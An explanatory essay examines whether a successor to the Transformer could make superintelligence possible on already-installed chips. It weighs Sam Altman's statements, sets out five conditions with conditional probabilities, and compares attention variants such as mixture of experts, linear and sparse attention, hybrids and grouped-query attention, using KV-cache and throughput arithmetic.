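# Could a New AI Architecture Bring Superintelligence on Today's Chips?

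## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. Most of today's leading AI systems build on the Transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. A neural network's architecture specifies which operations it performs and how information moves between them. According to one optimistic claim, researchers will find a successor to the Transformer, the successor will get far more out of each unit of computation, and the chips companies have already installed will then be enough for superintelligence.

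The short form of the claim is that "current chip stocks" will be enough. "Chip stocks" can mean the AI chips already installed in data centres or shares in the companies that make them, such as Nvidia. The two can move in different directions. A discovery that let existing chips do a hundred times more useful work might reduce orders for new ones and hurt Nvidia's shareholders, or it might make chips so valuable that orders rise. The installed chips are the main subject here, because nobody can work out what a breakthrough would do to the shares without some idea of what it would let the chips do. "Chip stock" here means the installed chips, and "chip shares" means the shares.

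### Models, chips and computation

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a computer runs the model over trillions of tokens and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the predictions. Inference is running the trained model, as when ChatGPT answers a question.

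Engineers count the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. An AI chip is a processor that does a great many of these at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and Nvidia's H100 GPU can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would then need 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak would finish in about 17 days. Lockwood (2026) notes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that training that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000.

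Inference can also require many chips. Lockwood, who worked on training clusters at Microsoft, used prices to estimate how many chips OpenAI's very large model of February 2025, GPT-4.5, needed. It cost 15 times as much per token as the company's mainstream model of the time. If the mainstream model ran on one server of eight GPUs, and if the profit margins were similar, a single copy of GPT-4.5 took up around 120 GPUs. This is a guess that depends on both assumptions, but it shows why a stock of chips large enough to train a system might still run only a modest number of copies of it.

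The Transformer's central operation is attention, which weighs every earlier piece of text by its relevance to the current one and mixes their contents accordingly. Take the sentence "The dogs behind the fence are barking." To predict "are" and not "is" after "fence", a model needs the plural "dogs", three words back, and has to give less weight to the nearer singular. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In symbols, for the token at position $i$:

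$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. If "dogs" gets a weight of 0.7 and "fence" a weight of 0.1, the mixture contains mostly information about the dogs. The model learns the grammar during training, which sets the parameters that produce the queries and keys.

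In this formula, the output at position $i$ does not depend on the output at position $i-1$. During training, the whole text is already there, so a chip can compute all positions of a layer at the same time. Long short-term memory (LSTM), the leading architecture for language modelling before the Transformer, does not allow this. An LSTM keeps a running summary of the text so far and updates it one token at a time, so the update for token 1,000 has to wait for the 999 before it. It can process many separate texts in parallel, but it still has to process each text one token at a time. A Transformer with 50 layers handles the same 1,000 tokens in 50 successive stages, each a huge batch of the kind of multiplications that GPUs do well. This advantage applies mostly to training, because a Transformer that is writing an answer still produces one token after another, as each new token depends on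 the last.

In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach argues that the Transformer succeeded more because it suits GPUs than because of any theoretical merit of attention, and expects that a successor will have to suit them too.

### Altman's two statements

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less demanding than superintelligence. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) describes AGI as AI that can "learn and apply knowledge at a level equal to or exceeding human intelligence". A system as good as a competent professional in every field would qualify. A superintelligence would have to far outperform the best mathematicians at mathematics and the best strategists at strategy. An AGI might help to build a superintelligence by doing AI research, but that further step would require computation of its own.

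The difference matters for the first of two statements by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that make the claim a current issue. When Altman and his colleagues took questions from the public on Reddit on 31 October 2024, one user asked, "Is AGI achievable with known hardware or will it take something entirely different?" Altman answered, "We believe it is achievable with current hardware." The wording comes from AIwire's *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA* (2024), which reproduced the exchange with light editing. Both the question and the answer concern AGI, so Altman's answer doesn't directly support the idea of superintelligence on existing chips. The press introduced the word "superintelligence". The headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 won’t be coming in 2025, according to Sam Altman* went on to call superintelligence achievable with today's hardware, and Lockwood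 repeated that version in 2026.

The reply also doesn't specify how many chips he had in mind. The user had asked about kinds of hardware, known or "entirely different", so the reply most naturally means that AGI needs no exotic new type of processor. Someone can believe that and still think the world needs ten times as many GPUs as it has. OpenAI's finances seem more consistent with needing many more chips. The Stanford Daily cites a September 2025 Reuters report that the company had raised its projected cash burn through 2029 to roughly $115 billion, largely because of computing costs. Much of that computing serves customers, though, so the figure is weak evidence of what AGI itself would take. The meaning of "current" has also changed. Lockwood takes it to mean Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but data centres have since filled up with newer chips.

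Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is “Achievable With Current Hardware”*, dismissed the statement as largely meaningless because the definition of AGI is disputed. He has a point, since without an agreed threshold, no measurement could show Altman to be wrong. This is less of a problem for superintelligence, because "far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work" is at least a demanding test, though people could still argue over "practically all".

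Altman made the second statement to an audience of students in early 2026, most probably at TreeHacks, Stanford's annual hackathon. He said he would bet that there was "another new architecture to find" and that it would be, in Dubach's transcription, "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Marcus reports in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman also advised using AI to look for such a breakthrough. A summary of the Reddit session on OpenAI's own forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), already lists an architecture breakthrough, perhaps one proposed by existing models, as something that might help achieve AGI.

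Altman seems to think that a large gain is waiting to be found and that AGI is coming with or without it. At TreeHacks he told the students that anyone then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI. In a later Stanford talk, covered in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, read the bet as an admission that the present method cannot reach AGI. Altman had written about fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and now he was telling people to look for a new architecture. But he can bet that a better method exists and still expect the present one to get there.

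The two statements together don't show that superintelligence is possible on the chips already installed without several further assumptions. One statement is about AGI and existing types of chip. The other is a bet on an architecture that nobody has described, and it mentions neither superintelligence nor the installed chips.

### Five conditions

For the claim to come true, all of the following have to hold:

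1. Somebody finds a successor to the Transformer.
2. The successor arrives before existing methods have reached superintelligence.
3. Its gain is large enough to make superintelligence possible.
4. It runs well on the chips that already exist.
5. The installed number of those chips suffices, for training the system and for running it.

Altman's advice to search with AI's help bears on the first of these. Some evidence suggests that AI can help, though on a much smaller scale than he has in mind. Dubach describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, sped up one piece of the code behind Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. He also describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent modify his training code and run five-minute tests on it. The agent found about 20 improvements that together reduced the measure he was optimising by 11%. These gains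 are real, but they come from tuning a known design, and agents could make many of them without ever finding a new architecture.

A gain as big as the Transformer's may not be enough. If superintelligence with today's methods would take 1,000 times the computation that the installed chips can supply in a year, a successor that cut the need by a factor of 50 would still leave the world 20 times short. If the shortfall were only tenfold, the same successor would be more than sufficient. The gain required therefore depends on the number of chips, but the two are worth discussing separately, mainly because the evidence on each is so different. Some writers think there are already enough chips. They use the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does.

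Good benchmark results would not show that a new architecture runs well on existing chips, either. Dubach expects that an architecture would lose to the Transformer if it scored twice as well on benchmarks but ran three times worse at inference.

It is tempting to give each condition a probability and multiply the five numbers. That works only if each number is a conditional probability, meaning the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones on the list hold. For three conditions A, B and C the rule is

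$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\times P(C\mid A \text{ and } B)$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Take some invented figures. Let the chance that someone finds a successor be 0.5, and the chance that its gain is large enough, given that someone finds it, be 0.4. Then comes the fit with existing chips. Of all the architectures that researchers propose, perhaps 30% run well on GPUs. But researchers would have discovered and tested this one on GPUs, and they could hardly have shown an enormous gain on hardware that it suited badly, so the right figure might be 0.9. The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Someone who put in 0.3 for the last step would get 0.06, a third of the proper answer.

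Dependence between conditions can also make an estimate too high. If AI systems become very good at research, they are more likely to find a successor, but existing methods are also more likely to reach superintelligence first. A forecaster who separately assigns a high probability to finding a successor and a low one to existing methods getting there first will overestimate the claim's probability. The number of conditions matters too. Five factors of 0.7 multiply to 0.17, so splitting a claim into enough conditions can make it look improbable unless the forecaster raises the later factors to reflect that the earlier conditions are met.

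The claim would also fail if superintelligence needed no breakthrough. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, takes roughly this position. Wang wrote in November 2026 that intelligence is no longer what keeps AI models from greatly surpassing humans in every field, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He drew a comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which a mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to prove with the help of the company's model Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof. Even if it stands, it is a result in only one field, where answers can be checked step by step. Altman himself, while defending language models in the later Stanford talk, granted that they "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks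 that call for good judgement, which sounds like a larger gap than the ones Wang describes.

Still, the probability of Wang's route has to be added separately. A forecaster might give the five conditions together a 10% chance, and existing methods a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence on the installed chips without a successor. The two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so this forecaster should put superintelligence on today's chips at 40%, while thinking the claim about a new architecture is probably false.

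## Telling a new architecture from a modified Transformer

Whether anybody has found a successor to the Transformer depends on what counts as one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 93 layers, and according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, only 24 use full attention. The other 69 use a mechanism that works partly like attention and partly like the older recurrent networks. Someone could call Kimi K3 either the first model beyond the Transformer to get near the frontier or another modified Transformer.

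A Transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Most proposed successors to the Transformer change only one of these parts.

### Three tests

The operation test concerns how a model moves information from one position to another. An LSTM uses a running summary, and a Transformer uses attention. A design passes if it uses something other than attention, so changing only the feed-forward networks is not enough.

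A design passes the size test if it forces engineers to rebuild as much as the Transformer did, and fails if they can swap it in for one component and keep the rest. As Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, older translation systems used a recurrent network to read the source sentence token by token and compress it into a limited summary, from which a second network wrote the translation. The summary couldn't hold all the information in a long sentence, so researchers added attention to give the second network access to the source. The Transformer then dropped recurrence, and engineers had to rebuild both the network and their way of training it.

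The scaling test concerns how performance improves with training compute. A language model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls roughly as a power of the compute $C$. Leaving out the part of the loss that no model can remove,

$$L(C)=a\,C^{-b}$$

A modification's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. This gain is the same at every scale if the modification lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ alone, but it grows with the compute budget if the modification raises $b$. Only the second kind passes the test. In an invented example, two designs perform equally at some small budget, and $b$ is 0.05 for the old design and 0.06 for the new one. If $C$ is measured in multiples of that budget, the new design needs only $C^{5/6}$ to match the old one at $C$, so its compute-equivalent gain is $C^{1/6}$. The gain is 10 at a million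 times the starting budget and 100 at a trillion times.

These tests can give different results, so a definition has to rank them. I'd count a design as a new architecture if it passes the operation test, and as a successor in the sense of Altman's bet only if it also passes the scaling test. The size test is the vaguest, so I'd use it mainly as a check. A design that passed only the scaling test would greatly affect what the installed chips can do, but I'd class it as a better Transformer. A superintelligence built on it would then be a success for existing methods.

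### Mixture of experts and sparse attention

In an ordinary ("dense") Transformer, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model splits that network into many small ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a typical case. A small router scores each of the 256 experts in a layer for the current token, and the layer runs the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The model has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion for each token. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training it on 29.2 trillion tokens took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with as many parameters would have needed about 4 × 10^25.

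Mixture of experts leaves attention unchanged, so it fails the operation test, but it changes how much performance a developer gets for a given amount of compute. MiniMax compared two small models, each with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and each trained on 500 billion tokens. Going from 32 experts with two active to 128 smaller experts with eight active raised the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 19.6 to 24.1, but barely changed the score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU (39.8 to 40.2). Because both models used experts and had the same scale, the experiment can't show whether the exponent $b$ changed.

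Sparse attention does alter attention, by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. Full attention over $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons between a query and a key, which is half a million for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache) and reread them for each new token. The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which limits each token's attention to the last few hundred or few thousand tokens. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, instead selects tokens by relevance in its V3.2 model. In each layer, a stripped-down form of attention called an "indexer" scores all the earlier tokens, and ordinary attention then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores.

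The computation this requires still grows with the square of the text's length, although people sometimes call it sub-quadratic attention. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* (Ivanov, 2026) explains why that name is wrong. DeepSeek's indexer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples its work. It needs about an eighth of the arithmetic of full attention, because it compares half as many dimensions, computes no values and uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. At 128,000 tokens, the average cost falls by a factor of about 3 for input and 7 for output, but the KV cache doesn't shrink.

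DeepSeek's V4 also shortens the cache. Some of its layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the merged entries, about 7,800 for a million-token text. Others merge fewer tokens at a time and attend only to the most relevant entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens unmerged. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* cites DeepSeek's own figures, which show that at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic for each new token and 10% of its KV cache. Raschka also points out that DeepSeek published no ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps everything else fixed. The smaller V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most benchmarks before fine-tuning, but DeepSeek had also improved the data and the training method, so nobody outside the company can tell how the new attention affected quality.

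All these designs still compare queries with keys and mix values, but over a shorter list. Grouped-query attention also compares queries with keys and mixes values, but it lets several queries share one set of keys and values. *Power-based Partial Attention* (2026) makes the length of the list adjustable with a parameter $p$. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the amount of computation goes smoothly from growing in proportion to the text's length to growing with its square. Any value of $p$ chosen as the boundary between a Transformer and a new architecture would be arbitrary.

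### Linear attention and state-space models

Linear attention is a bigger departure, and the algebra shows why it is awkward to classify. Take the attention formula and remove both the exponential and the division that makes the weights add up to one. The weight of token $s$ is then simply $k_s\cdot q_t$, and the output is

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}(k_s\cdot q_t)\,v_s=\Big(\sum_{s\le t}v_sk_s^{\top}\Big)q_t=S_t\,q_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$$

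Each product $v_sk_s^{\top}$ is a square table of numbers. The model adds each token's table to a running total $S$ and can then discard the token's key and value. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, $S$ holds 16,384 numbers no matter how long the text is. The KV cache for a single attention operation with keys and values of the same size would hold 256 million numbers after a million tokens.

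This makes linear attention a recurrent network, with $S$ as its running summary. Its update is linear, unlike an LSTM's, so during training chips can split the text into chunks and do much of the work in parallel.

Mamba, the best-known rival to attention, comes from the family of state-space models, in which a hidden state changes by a linear rule at each step. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) puts its second version, Mamba-2, in the same notation as attention. The only addition to the update above is a forgetting factor $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

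$$S_t=\gamma_tS_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}\quad\Rightarrow\quad o_t=\sum_{s\le t}(\gamma_{s+1}\cdots\gamma_t)\,(k_s\cdot q_t)\,v_s$$

The left-hand equation describes a recurrent network. Writing out its steps gives the right-hand equation, which describes the same model as attention with a discount for age in place of the exponential. This relationship was already known in 2020, the year of a paper called "Transformers are RNNs", which is listed in the bibliography of efficient attention by Gwern, a writer on AI.

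The operation test is therefore better worded as whether the model can still retrieve each earlier token separately. Full attention can, but a fixed table can do so only up to a point. If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the undecayed $S$ by key $k_j$ returns exactly the value $v_j$. But a 128-dimensional space can hold only 128 such keys, and with more than that, the stored values start to mix. A pure Mamba or linear-attention model therefore passes the reworded test, despite the algebra.

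Newer variants use the limited room better. The delta rule first looks up what the table already returns for a key and then writes only the correction, with a step size $\beta_t$:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting factor to this. Kimi Delta Attention, the mechanism in most layers of Kimi K3, gives each dimension of the key its own forgetting rate. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested such mechanisms on small puzzles, such as repeating a random sequence backwards or recalling which number had followed a given letter. Kimi Delta Attention did best and Mamba-2 failed every puzzle. The models had only two layers, so the results are evidence about the mechanisms but little evidence of how a large Mamba model would do. *Log-Linear Attention* (Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead let the number of tables grow with the logarithm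 of the text's length. Its versions of Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet performed well against the originals.

Pure models of this kind have done respectably at small sizes. Ivanov mentions a few Mamba models with 7 billion parameters, including Codestral Mamba, that their developers found as good as comparable Transformers or slightly better. He believes that such models fall behind at the frontier, mainly because he knows of no frontier model that uses the design. This evidence is indirect, since developers may also avoid the design because its software is immature. Sun, who led the pre-training of MiniMax-M2, gives some support to this explanation in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which says that many linear designs leave much of a GPU idle even in training because memory access limits their speed.

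### Hybrid models

Most developers who use linear attention keep some full attention too. AI21 Labs' Jamba, released in 2024, mixes attention with Mamba layers. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 is also a hybrid. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Next combines Gated DeltaNet with attention and uses 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time.

*Kimi Linear* probably has the best published comparison between a hybrid and a well-tuned Transformer. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens using the same recipe. Their hybrid repeats a pattern of three layers of Kimi Delta Attention followed by one layer of full attention. It scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 47.2 for the full-attention model and 47.9 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet. Compared with full attention, it also cut the KV cache by up to 75% and generated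 text up to six times as fast with a million-token context.

The team chose the three-to-one ratio of linear to full attention layers using smaller models with about 650 million active parameters. In these ablations in *Kimi Linear*, the hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.65 on text from outside the training data (lower is better), compared with 5.77 for full attention throughout. With fifteen linear layers to each full one, perplexity rose to 5.82, so most of the full attention layers could be replaced, but some were still needed.

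Ivanov focuses on that last part. With full attention in a quarter of the layers, the compute needed for attention at long lengths falls to a quarter of what it was but still grows with the square of the length. He calls *Kimi Linear* "incremental improvement number 93595 to the transformer architecture", though he praises the work itself. His arithmetic is right, but how compute grows with the length of the text is separate from the scaling test. The Transformer itself replaced recurrent networks, even though its compute grows with the square of the length and theirs grows only in proportion to it. A successor could be quadratic too, and a linear design might learn no more from its training data than a Transformer does. Sun makes a similar point when he describes efficient attention as a race to save compute, and says that anyone who wanted the same quality from fewer training tokens would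 probably bet on something else.

MiniMax has gone back and forth. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 was a hybrid of full attention and Lightning Attention, a linear attention with a fixed forgetting factor, and on the standard benchmarks of the time it looked as good as full attention. At larger scale it turned out to be clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several separate facts to reach an answer. For M2, in October 2025, the company returned to full attention in every layer. It had also tried converting M2 to a mixture of full attention and sliding windows, with these results, the last three after fine-tuning:

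| Benchmark | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, word extraction, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, word extraction, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB (translation learned from the prompt), English to Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |

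A developer who tested only short texts would have seen no difference. Still, the experiment is weaker evidence about models that have sliding windows from the start. Sun explains that early in pre-training, some parts of the network had specialised in looking up distant tokens, and later training could hardly change them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, reports a better result for sliding windows. Attention weights normally have to add up to one, even when nothing in the window is relevant. Xiaomi added a learned term that lets the weights on real tokens shrink towards zero, and found that models with mostly sliding windows then matched or beat full attention.

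Scholak (2025), whose team builds hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* to readers who took MiniMax's account as proof that efficient attention was dead, since the company had not claimed that. By May 2026, MiniMax was moving away from full attention again. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports that the company announced a sparse attention method, apparently for its next model, M3. MiniMax claims speed-ups at a million tokens of 9.7 times for reading the prompt and 15.6 times for writing.

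MiniMax's experience is a reason for caution about *Kimi Linear*, because 1.4 trillion tokens is about a twentieth of what M2 trained on, and a weakness might appear only with more training. Kimi K3 reduces this worry. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models the company tested. Moonshot AI reports that scaling efficiency improved about 2.5 times over its previous model, Kimi K2. That figure combines the effects of new attention, new connections between layers, sparser experts, and better training and data, so the attention alone presumably contributed less. It is also a single number, so it doesn't show whether the gain grows with scale.

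*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Alibaba's newer hybrid, which beats a predecessor with about three times as many parameters on eight of fourteen benchmarks. But comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of the attention design either.

I would not call Kimi K3 a new architecture. Its 24 full-attention layers can still reach any earlier token, and the ablations suggest it needs some of them. *Kimi Linear* also presents its design as a "drop-in replacement" for full attention, and a drop-in replacement fails the size test almost by definition. I am somewhat cautious about this judgment because of the history of translation systems. Recurrent networks with attention were hybrids too, and attention, which researchers had added to help the recurrent network, eventually replaced it.

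### Diffusion, loops and joint embeddings

Some proposals keep attention and change something else, such as the order in which the model writes. A text diffusion model starts with an answer that is all blanks, fills in some of them, and repeats until none remain. Ivanov explains that if it writes 100 tokens in ten rounds, each round processes all 100 positions, so the model does 1,000 units of work. An ordinary model does 100, because it processes each new token once. Diffusion can still be faster, because GPUs run a few large operations more efficiently than many small ones, and it needs no KV cache. The network is usually a Transformer whose attention covers both earlier and later positions, so diffusion fails the operation test. Ivanov knows of no frontier model that works this way.

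Looped models run the same layers several times. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which Gwern's bibliography lists under recurrence. Ten layers that run five times do the computation of fifty layers with the parameters of ten. The recurrence goes through the depth of the network, while attention still carries information between positions in the text. For the scaling test, a fair comparison would have to hold compute fixed, because a model that loops five times may beat a Transformer with the same number of parameters only because it does five times as much computation.

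The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), proposed by deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, is mostly a change in what the network learns to predict, despite its name. In a typical version, training hides part of an image or video. One network turns the visible part into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and another does the same for the hidden part. A third network predicts the hidden part's embedding from the visible part's, so the system never has to predict individual pixels, many of which are unpredictable and unimportant. The networks that produce the embeddings can be ordinary Transformers, and JEPA then fails the operation test. It does better on the size test, because giving up next-token prediction would force developers to rebuild most of their training. The scaling test is hard to apply because JEPA's loss measures distances between embeddings and can't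 be plotted on the same curve as a language model's loss. Researchers would have to compare the two on tasks that both can do.

### Training methods and unpublished designs

A large jump in capability does not need a new architecture. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, came from reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and a checker scores each attempt, for instance by running tests on the code. Training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The same network can be trained this way repeatedly. MiniMax released M2, M2.5 and M2.7 within a year, and SemiAnalysis describes M2.7 as a continuation of the same design, with 62 layers and 256 experts as before. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* credits most of the model's practical ability to the work done after pre-training.

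It is risky to infer anything about architecture from a ranking of finished models because, as Raschka (2025) notes, their data, training techniques and settings vary widely and developers often document them badly. Outsiders can at least look at the layers of open models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architecture of their leading models, so people who call these models Transformers are partly guessing from older publications, prices, speeds and what open competitors do. In the discussion under Ivanov's post, a reader wondered whether Google had already built a sub-quadratic attention out of its search technology, which would explain how its models handle more than a million tokens. Ivanov replied that Google seemed to be good at efficient attention, but he had no view on whether it was sub-quadratic or just used less compute. If one of these companies had replaced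 three quarters of its attention layers, as Moonshot AI did, outsiders might well not know.

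## What grouped-query attention changes and what it does not

Grouped-query attention (GQA) is a smaller change than any of the hybrids. It shares keys and values among several queries, which can let a server handle about eight times as many long conversations at once. This is a smaller step towards superintelligence on today's chips than it might seem, because nearly all of the benefit comes when a trained model is running, and training takes about as much computation as before.

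### Heads and the KV cache

The attention formula given earlier describes a single head. A Transformer layer has many heads, each with its own parameters, so each computes different queries, keys and values from the same text. In "The dogs behind the fence are barking", one head might give most of its weight to "dogs", which makes the verb plural, and another to "fence", which gives the location. The layer transforms the heads' outputs and adds them up. The original Transformer used this design, which is called multi-head attention.

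Thanks to the KV cache, a model that is writing an answer doesn't have to recompute the keys and values of earlier tokens for every new one. The cache for one text takes up

$$\text{bytes}=2\times L\times n\times h_{kv}\times d_h\times s$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ the number of tokens, $h_{kv}$ the number of heads with their own keys and values, $d_h$ the length of each key or value (the head dimension), and $s$ the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because the model stores both keys and values.

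In a model with 80 layers, 64 heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes to the cache. A conversation of 32,768 tokens needs about 86 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the conversation would not fit even if the model's parameters took no space.

The chip also has to read the whole cache again for each new token. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out when this becomes the bottleneck. Let $d$ be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and $b$ the number of texts the chip handles at once. Leaving out constant factors, the ratio of memory access to arithmetic during writing is

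$$\frac{n}{d}+\frac{1}{b}$$

The second term comes from reading the parameters. It shrinks as the chip handles more texts at once, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. The first term comes from reading the caches. It doesn't shrink with more texts, because each text has its own cache. AI chips can do roughly 100 operations in the time they take to fetch one number. When a text is about as long as $d$, the ratio is near one, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

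During training, the chip processes all positions together, so it reads each key and value once for many queries. Shazeer's ratio for this case is $1/d_h+1/(bn)$, which is below 1% for a head dimension of 128 and any realistic amount of text. A smaller cache therefore can't speed up ordinary training by much.

### Multi-query and grouped-query attention

Shazeer's remedy, multi-query attention, gives each head its own queries but makes all heads share one set of keys and values. With $h$ heads, the cache shrinks by a factor of $h$, and the term $n/d$ becomes $n/(dh)$. He tested it on English-to-German translation with two models, each with 211 million parameters and eight heads. The multi-query model had fewer parameters in its attention layers, so he enlarged its feed-forward networks to make up the difference.

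The decoder, which writes the translation, took 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46, a twelvefold speed-up. Training time hardly changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token. Quality dropped slightly, with perplexity rising from about 4.15 to 4.22 and BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, falling from 26.7 to 26.5 on the development data. Shazeer also tried using fewer or smaller heads. A model with a single full-sized head scored only 25.8 BLEU, so the separate queries seem to be worth keeping.

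In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch with multi-query attention. The loss often jumped during pre-training, and the finished models failed outright when the team fine-tuned them on tasks with long inputs.

Grouped-query attention (GQA) is a compromise between multi-head and multi-query attention. It divides the query heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and values. A model with 64 query heads and eight groups has eight key-value heads, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be with multi-head attention. GQA with one group is the same as multi-query attention, and with 64 groups it is the same as multi-head attention.

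Ainslie and colleagues did not train a GQA model from scratch. They took a finished T5 model, averaged the parameters that produce the keys and values within each group, and continued training for 5% of the original number of steps. This took about 600 chip-days on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. They then measured the average score on seven datasets for summarisation, translation and question answering:

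| Model | Average score | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, multi-head | 46.0 | 0.37 |
| T5-XXL, multi-head | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| T5-XXL, GQA with eight groups | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| T5-XXL, multi-query | 46.6 | 0.24 |

GQA made the larger model more than five times as fast and lowered its score by only 0.1 points. The larger model with GQA was also faster than the smaller one without it. But Ainslie and colleagues warn that their measure of summary quality, which counts overlapping words, is flawed, especially for long outputs. The comparison also can't show how well a model trained with GQA from the start would perform.

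GQA is clearly a modified Transformer. Engineers could convert an already trained model to GQA with a twentieth as much training as it originally took, so the change falls far short of passing the size test. It also fails the operation test, because every head can still retrieve each earlier token separately.

### How many users one server can hold

With eight key-value heads instead of 64, the example model needs 327,680 bytes per token, or 10 GiB for the text of 32,768 tokens. This design is realistic, since *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure per token for Qwen-2.5 72B, an Alibaba model that uses GQA.

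A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. If the model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, they take up 140 GB and leave 500 GB for caches. That is enough for five users with texts of this length under multi-head attention, and for 46 under GQA. Per chip, the number goes from less than one user to almost six. Real servers also need working memory, so they hold somewhat fewer users, but they can hold many more if the conversations are short.

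With GQA, the server also produces more tokens per second in total. To produce one more token for each user, it reads the parameters once and each user's cache once. With multi-head attention it reads about 570 GB to produce five tokens, and with GQA it reads about 630 GB to produce 46. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so the whole server could produce at most about 235 tokens per second with multi-head attention and about 1,900 with GQA.

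In theory, multi-query attention would shrink the cache to 1.25 GiB and make room for hundreds of users, but much of that saving can disappear when engineers split a large model over several chips. Ainslie and colleagues point out that the standard way of splitting a model copies the single key-value head to each chip. Eight copies of one head fill as much memory as GQA's eight different heads, so GQA provides better quality for almost no extra memory.

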